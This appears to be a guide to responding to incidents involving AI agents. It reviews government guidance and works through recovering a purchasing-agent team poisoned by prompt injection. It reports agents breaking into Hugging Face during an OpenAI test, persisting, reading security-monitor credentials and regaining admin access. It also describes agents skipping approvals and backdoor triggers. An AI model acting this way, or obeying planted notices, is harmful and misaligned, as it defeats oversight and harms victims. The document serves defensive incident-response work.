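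The agents left test code and invented material as a by-product of their work, whereas human intruders usually plant false clues on purpose. This misleading evidence helped lead Hugging Face to rebuild far more than it could show was compromised. Elastic recommends treating repeated commands, malformed commands and references to tests as context for understanding an alert, but not as grounds for blocking activity automatically.

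The SANS panel warned that the next intruder may be quieter, because nobody had told these agents to avoid detection. The agents did scramble their data and clean up after themselves, but they also made thousands of failed attempts within a few days. An attacker who told agents to make only a few attempts a day would give defenders far fewer alerts to connect.

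## Official incident-response guidance and a worked recovery

Three months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do things nobody authorized. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, a description that closely fits the OpenAI test. Companies that only use such agents, like the one with the purchasing team, may also apply the practices.

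| Stage | Practices | Example for the purchasing team |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organization and its staff ready | The researcher has no access to the payment tool, and staff rehearse a wrong payment |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | A monitor reports every change to a supplier's bank details, and staff test it each week |
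| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down the activity | Staff pause the agents and save the trace |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Staff try out the repaired team with a fake payment tool |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | The company calls the supplier and the bank |

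Several of the preparations address weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had exploited. The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure and restricting agents to intended communication channels. They also advise organizations to map the places where agents could persist or exchange messages without permission. OpenAI's package repository was such a place. The agencies further recommend designing security controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

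The agencies also tell each organization to write down its response to defined scenarios and to score incidents by severity. They list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each organization needs its own scale, and two companies may label very different incidents "severe".

### Monitors, evidence and the decision to stop

ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, gives more detail on monitoring in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, recommends logging agents' tool calls, memory use and privilege changes, and raising an alert when an agent's actions differ from its stated intention.

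The six agencies recommend protecting monitors mainly by limiting what agents can access. Agents should not be able to write to logs, and deleting a log should require a person's approval. Several independent monitors should check agents' reports against system records. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool, which shows why monitors need this protection.

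A monitor can stop sending alerts even if nobody has tampered with it, and the failure may go unnoticed for a month, so it needs to be tested as well as protected. The purchasing company could change a test supplier's bank details once a week and check that the alert reaches a person.

It is less clear how far one AI system should supervise another. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reads the October document as a warning against relying only on AI to monitor agents, but the sentences Johnson quotes are only about using AI to test safety controls by attacking them. The concern about monitoring is still real. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for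 people to read.

Collecting evidence can conflict with the advice to use single-use infrastructure. Deleting a sandbox after each task stops an intruder from persisting in it, but also destroys the agent's files and working state. An organization that follows both practices has to copy the evidence out before deleting the sandbox.

The agencies recommend mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate agents. These mechanisms are of little use if the people on call don't know which findings require them to stop a test. Johnson also describes "shut down policies" that govern when a company should take a model or test offline. OpenAI lacked an effective one on June 27, when its staff correctly identified the message board and let the test run.

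The decision to restart deserves as much care. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 after repairing the repository, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Johnson says that under the October guidance, executives should be more personally involved in pausing or restarting a project and should decide only after hearing the risks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more gradual approach to restarting. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it had promised to make before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. On October 1 it announced that it could resume most testing, with more security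 work still to do.

### Deciding in advance who may act

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers agents used by attackers, not those an organization runs itself. Agentic offensive frameworks, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, use language-model agents to automate stages of an intrusion. By November, CISA had responded to numerous cases at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the attackers rely on familiar methods and weaknesses but work faster and attack more targets.

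CISA posted the alert on November 30 and emailed it to subscribers on December 1. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) summarizes it as a call for "faster containment," a phrase CISA doesn't use. The alert asks organizations to name the people who may carry out containment actions, and to approve and test those actions before an incident. This should speed up containment because responders won't have to stop to get permission. CISA also advises moving logs to a separate, protected system and practicing the capture of disk images and memory.

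The FBI published a six-step plan called Countershift the next day. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes several security vendors on the two releases. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens also highlights settling authority beforehand. Harry Thomas of Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Vendors have products to sell, but the difficulty Thomas describes doesn't depend on any particular product.

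Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, suggests preparing a decision tree around two questions: what can the company isolate without breaking production, and how much harm could doing nothing cause? For the purchasing team, pausing payments for an afternoon might mean a few late invoices, so the company could let any night-shift employee do it. Canceling orders could stop a supplier's production line, so that might require a manager.

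### Was the agent instructed?

The October definition of a control incident covers significant uninstructed actions, and it treats anything caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. The operator policy an agent violates can be explicit or implicit, so the buyer's actions can still count as a control incident even if nobody had explicitly forbidden them.

Other official and research definitions divide the cases differently. The NSA (2026) press release for the same document describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That wording would include a payment caused by an attacker's planted notice. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories at a NIST workshop in May: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse or malfunction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI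 Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

| Definition | The buyer pays an account from a planted notice | The buyer skips a required signature on its own |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA, control incident | No | Yes, if significant |
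| NSA press release, control incident | Yes | Yes |
| Raunak and Cihon | Attack on an AI system | Malfunction |
| Somani and colleagues, loss of control | No, because the harm is too small | No, because the harm is too small |

Whether anyone instructed the action affects the repair, but responders will rarely know the answer in the first hour. Suppose they learn of the $9,600 payment at 11:00. By noon they might have one of these findings:

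| Finding by noon | Suggests | Could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| A page that the researcher read contains a false bank notice | Prompt injection | The buyer got the account number from somewhere else |
| The trace contains no planted text | Uninstructed misbehaviour | The log is incomplete, or an ordinary-looking phrase triggered a backdoor |
| The buyer added a payee to avoid the approval rule | Uninstructed misbehaviour | An earlier message told it to skip approval |
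| The same model made a similar payment at another company | A backdoor or a habit from training | Both agents read the same page |

Backdoors are the hardest case. A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives a trigger chosen by the attacker, which could be something as ordinary as an invoice format. The trace would then show a harmless-looking invoice followed by a strange payment. A company that uses the model through an API can't inspect its weights or training data, so it may never discover the backdoor.

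One event can also contain both kinds of action. If the planted notice told the buyer to use a new account, and the buyer then deleted an approval record so the payment would go through, the attacker instructed only the first action. The October document allows for this, because it excludes injected actions only as the "primary cause" of a control incident. A single label for the event would hide the deletion, which the company would need to raise with the model's developer.

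The first hour's work therefore shouldn't depend on the label. Pausing the agents, saving evidence and revoking credentials make sense for every case in the table. Responders can record the cause as undetermined and settle it later, when it affects what they repair and whom they notify.

### What the guidance offers victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells cloud incident response, and therefore has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need help.

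The guidance calls for organizations to create channels for receiving reports and information from affected third parties (practice 2.3) and to coordinate with those parties (practice 8). Both practices are voluntary and apply to the organization whose agents misbehaved, so a victim can't use practice 8 to make a developer hand over logs.

A victim may also not know which developer to contact. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 but didn't learn whose they were until a week later, so a reporting channel at OpenAI would have helped only if Hugging Face had thought to write to it. A victim could instead send the same technical details to every large AI developer and ask each to search its own outgoing traffic. Practice 2.3 would at least ensure that somebody received the request.

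Parnes is right that the document is a manual for the other side, although it would be too strong to say it has nothing for victims. Victims can find some advice elsewhere. Companies can use a SANS readiness checklist to check whether their plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. They can also check whether they could prove that nobody had altered their files, or could only report finding no evidence of changes.

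In November, NIST listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Those three roles don't cover Hugging Face's position in July, when agents it had not built, deployed or used broke into its systems.

### A poisoned page and nine events

The May guidance puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The six agencies recommend judging each action by its likely impact and how easily it could be reversed, and requiring human approval where an error would be serious. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A buyer agent that can send $9,600 arguably exceeds that limit. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions were carried out through a trusted agent.

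Suppose something similar happens to the purchasing team. The company saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the shared memory, at 9:00 and again at 10:00. Between 9:20 and 10:50, the trace records nine events:

| Time | Agent | What it read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | Researcher | Supplier B's page | Saved a note of lamp prices |
| 9:40 | Researcher | Supplier A's poisoned page | Saved a note with an account ending 5518 |
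| 10:05 | Record-keeper | The account note | Updated Supplier A's record |
| 10:15 | Buyer | Supplier A's record | Paid $9,600 for forty chairs |
| 10:20 | Buyer | The payment result | Saved the note "Supplier A's new bank details confirmed" |
| 10:30 | Planner | The confirmation note and Supplier A's record | Saved a payment template |
| 10:35 | Buyer | The template | Scheduled a $3,100 payment for Friday |
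| 10:40 | Record-keeper | Supplier A's record | E-mailed the account number to a branch office |
| 10:50 | Buyer, in a new session | The lamp prices | Paid Supplier B $1,200 for lamps |

At 11:00, a finance employee notices that the account for the chairs isn't on the approved list.

Restarting the researcher, which read the poisoned page, would not remove the false account number. By 11:00 the number is in the supplier record and the template, and the buyer will keep using both. The new researcher can also read its predecessor's note in the shared memory, along with a second note confirming it. If it checks Supplier A's website, it will find the same poisoned page. Friday's payment will go out on schedule without further action by any agent. Cutting the researcher's edges in the message graph or steering its activations would not change any of this either.

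In Vaid's experiments, replacing an agent removed most of its cheating habit, but the new agent had an empty shared record. In this case, the problem is in the shared record.

### Freeze, preserve, revoke

The company should freeze all five agents. It knows about one bad payment but not how far the number has spread, and if it paused only the buyer, the other four agents could still copy the number. It should suspend the agents with their working state intact, because ending their processes might erase the text in each agent's context, which is some of the best evidence of why the agent acted.

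The freeze also has to cover the payment system because of Friday's payment, and somebody should call the bank within the same few minutes. Reversing outside actions is normally a later step, but the chance of stopping the $9,600 payment shrinks while the investigators work.

Next, staff save the evidence somewhere the agents can't write. Besides the trace, they need:

- each agent's context, instructions and model version
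- the shared memory, with a history of who wrote each entry
- the page as the researcher received it, since the attacker can change the live version
- the bank's and the e-mail system's own records

Then they revoke credentials. The buyer's payment token is the obvious one, but an agent may also hold passwords for service accounts or tokens that let it act for another agent. Saul recommends cataloging all of these before an incident, so the company can work from that list at 11:20. They should also revoke any password stored in the shared memory, because nobody can be sure yet that the planted notice did nothing except change an account number. On July 19, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind.

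Freezing the agents before revoking their credentials prevents them from looking for another way in when a password is refused. If somebody outside is already using the credentials, revocation should come first, because freezing the agents won't stop the intruder. In either case, the company should issue new credentials only after it has restored the system. Otherwise, whatever it is trying to remove may obtain them.

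### Tracing what came from the page

Searching the memory for "5518" would find the account note, the supplier record and the template. It would miss the confirmation note, which contains no number and is probably the most misleading entry. Similarly, Hugging Face's plain search of its logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company eventually found.

A better method is to follow what each agent read. Start with a set containing only the poisoned page, then repeat:

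new set = old set ∪ everything produced by a step that had read something in the old set

The process ends when a pass adds nothing:

| Pass | Items added |
|---|---|
| 1 | The account note |
| 2 | Supplier A's record |
| 3 | The $9,600 payment, the template and the e-mail |
| 4 | The confirmation note and the scheduled payment |
| 5 | None |

Seven of the nine events are affected, all except the lamp prices and the lamp payment. The method needs a log of reads as well as writes. Without one, the company can only treat everything after 9:40 as suspect. The six agencies recommend a similar log of which tools the agents used and what information they retrieved.

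The rule has to count everything in an agent's context as read, because a language model's output can depend on any of it. If the buyer had bought the lamps in the same session as the chairs, the lamp payment would have joined the set, and a person would have had to clear it even though nothing was wrong with it. Short sessions keep the set manageable, whereas nearly everything would end up in it if a team's agents kept one session open for weeks.

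*Tether* (2026) applies related ideas at the operating-system level. It combines a policy engine with a transactional sandbox and tracks the origin of files and of messages between programs. Changes in a transaction stay provisional until the system commits them, so it can discard a bad batch as a whole. This could work well for the supplier record, but not for a payment, which the bank won't treat as provisional.

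### Restoring the memory

The 10:00 checkpoint is the most recent, but it already contains the account note. The company has to check that the researcher hadn't read the same page on an earlier day, then restore the 9:00 checkpoint. It loses two hours of work. In general, if *D* is the time between the poisoning and the freeze and *I* is the time between checkpoints, the loss is between *D* and *D* + *I*. Here *D* is 80 minutes and *I* is 60, so the loss had to be between 80 and 140 minutes. More frequent checkpoints would save at most 60 minutes, and faster detection would save more.

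The company could instead keep the current memory and delete the four affected entries. This preserves the lamp prices, but it works only if the tracing found every affected entry, whereas restoring the checkpoint requires only that the checkpoint be clean. After two hours, restoring is the safer choice and leaves little work to redo. If the company had discovered the note after three weeks, it might have had no checkpoint that old, or been unable to redo three weeks of orders, and selective deletion could have been the only practical option.

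The May guidance recommends versioning and rollback to "known-good agent behaviours". This wording could lead a company to make the wrong repair to the purchasing team. The buyer's model, instructions and software were the same at 11:00 as at 9:00, so reinstalling yesterday's version would change nothing, and the company has to roll back the data instead. Hugging Face could replace suspect servers with clean standard images, but no standard image exists for a company's own supplier records. The six agencies also give no figures for how often rollback works or how long it takes.

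The restored memory reflects the state of things at 9:00 and has no record of the lamp purchase, so the agents may buy the lamps again. The company therefore has to update the memory before anyone resumes work. It can check the lamp-price note against Supplier B's page and copy it into the restored memory. It should record the lamp payment as already made, without running it again, and give each completed payment a unique number so that the payment tool rejects duplicates.

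Copying checked results is safer than asking the agents to repeat the morning's work. As the six agencies point out, an agent given an apparently identical prompt may act differently the second time.

### Actions outside the system

No checkpoint covers the bank or the branch office. Where the company can't reverse an action, it has to compensate for it with a new one:

| Outside action | Response | What may remain |
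|---|---|---|
| $9,600 sent to the false account | Ask the bank to recall it | The money may be gone, and the company still owes Supplier A for the chairs |
| $3,100 scheduled for Friday | Cancel it and schedule a payment to the correct account | Nothing, if staff act before Friday |
| E-mail to the branch office | Send a correction and ask the branch to search its records | The branch may already have paid the account |
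| $1,200 paid to Supplier B | None | A correct payment |

The e-mail deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. If the branch has its own purchasing agents, one of them may have saved the number, and the branch would then need the same freeze and tracing. Deleting the original message won't help. The company should also phone Supplier A, using a number it already had on file, because the supplier's website still shows the notice to other customers.

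### Testing, then resuming in stages

The restored team would probably fail in the same way if it read the page again, because the company has so far repaired only the damage. The fix should not depend on the agents' judgment. A few lines of ordinary code can hold any payment to a changed account until an employee confirms the change by phone. The six agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions, but that would have added little here because the other agents would have consulted the same supplier record and approved.

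Staff can then test the team on a copy of the system with a fake payment tool. The tests should include the saved page, several rewordings of it, and a genuine change of bank details that an employee has confirmed. If the new rule also blocks the genuine change, employees will soon look for ways around it.

One successful run proves little. If *n* independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the team's failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The limit applies only to the kinds of page that staff thought to test. The payment rule is easier to check because it is code and gives the same answer every time.

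The May guidance recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them again after failures. For the purchasing team, the phases might be:

| Phase | What the agents may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research suppliers, with a person approving each change to the shared memory | A week without a false entry |
| 2 | Prepare orders but not pay | Staff find no errors in 50 orders |
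| 3 | Pay after a person approves each payment | Staff reject none of 100 payments for a wrong account |
| 4 | Pay accounts that haven't changed | No further phase |

These thresholds are examples, and a company that places ten orders a month would need smaller ones. A company should set its thresholds before the first phase begins, because by the third week there will be a backlog of orders and pressure to declare the agents safe. If an unexplained account number appears in any phase, the team should return to the freeze. Even in phase 4, a person still reviews every changed account.
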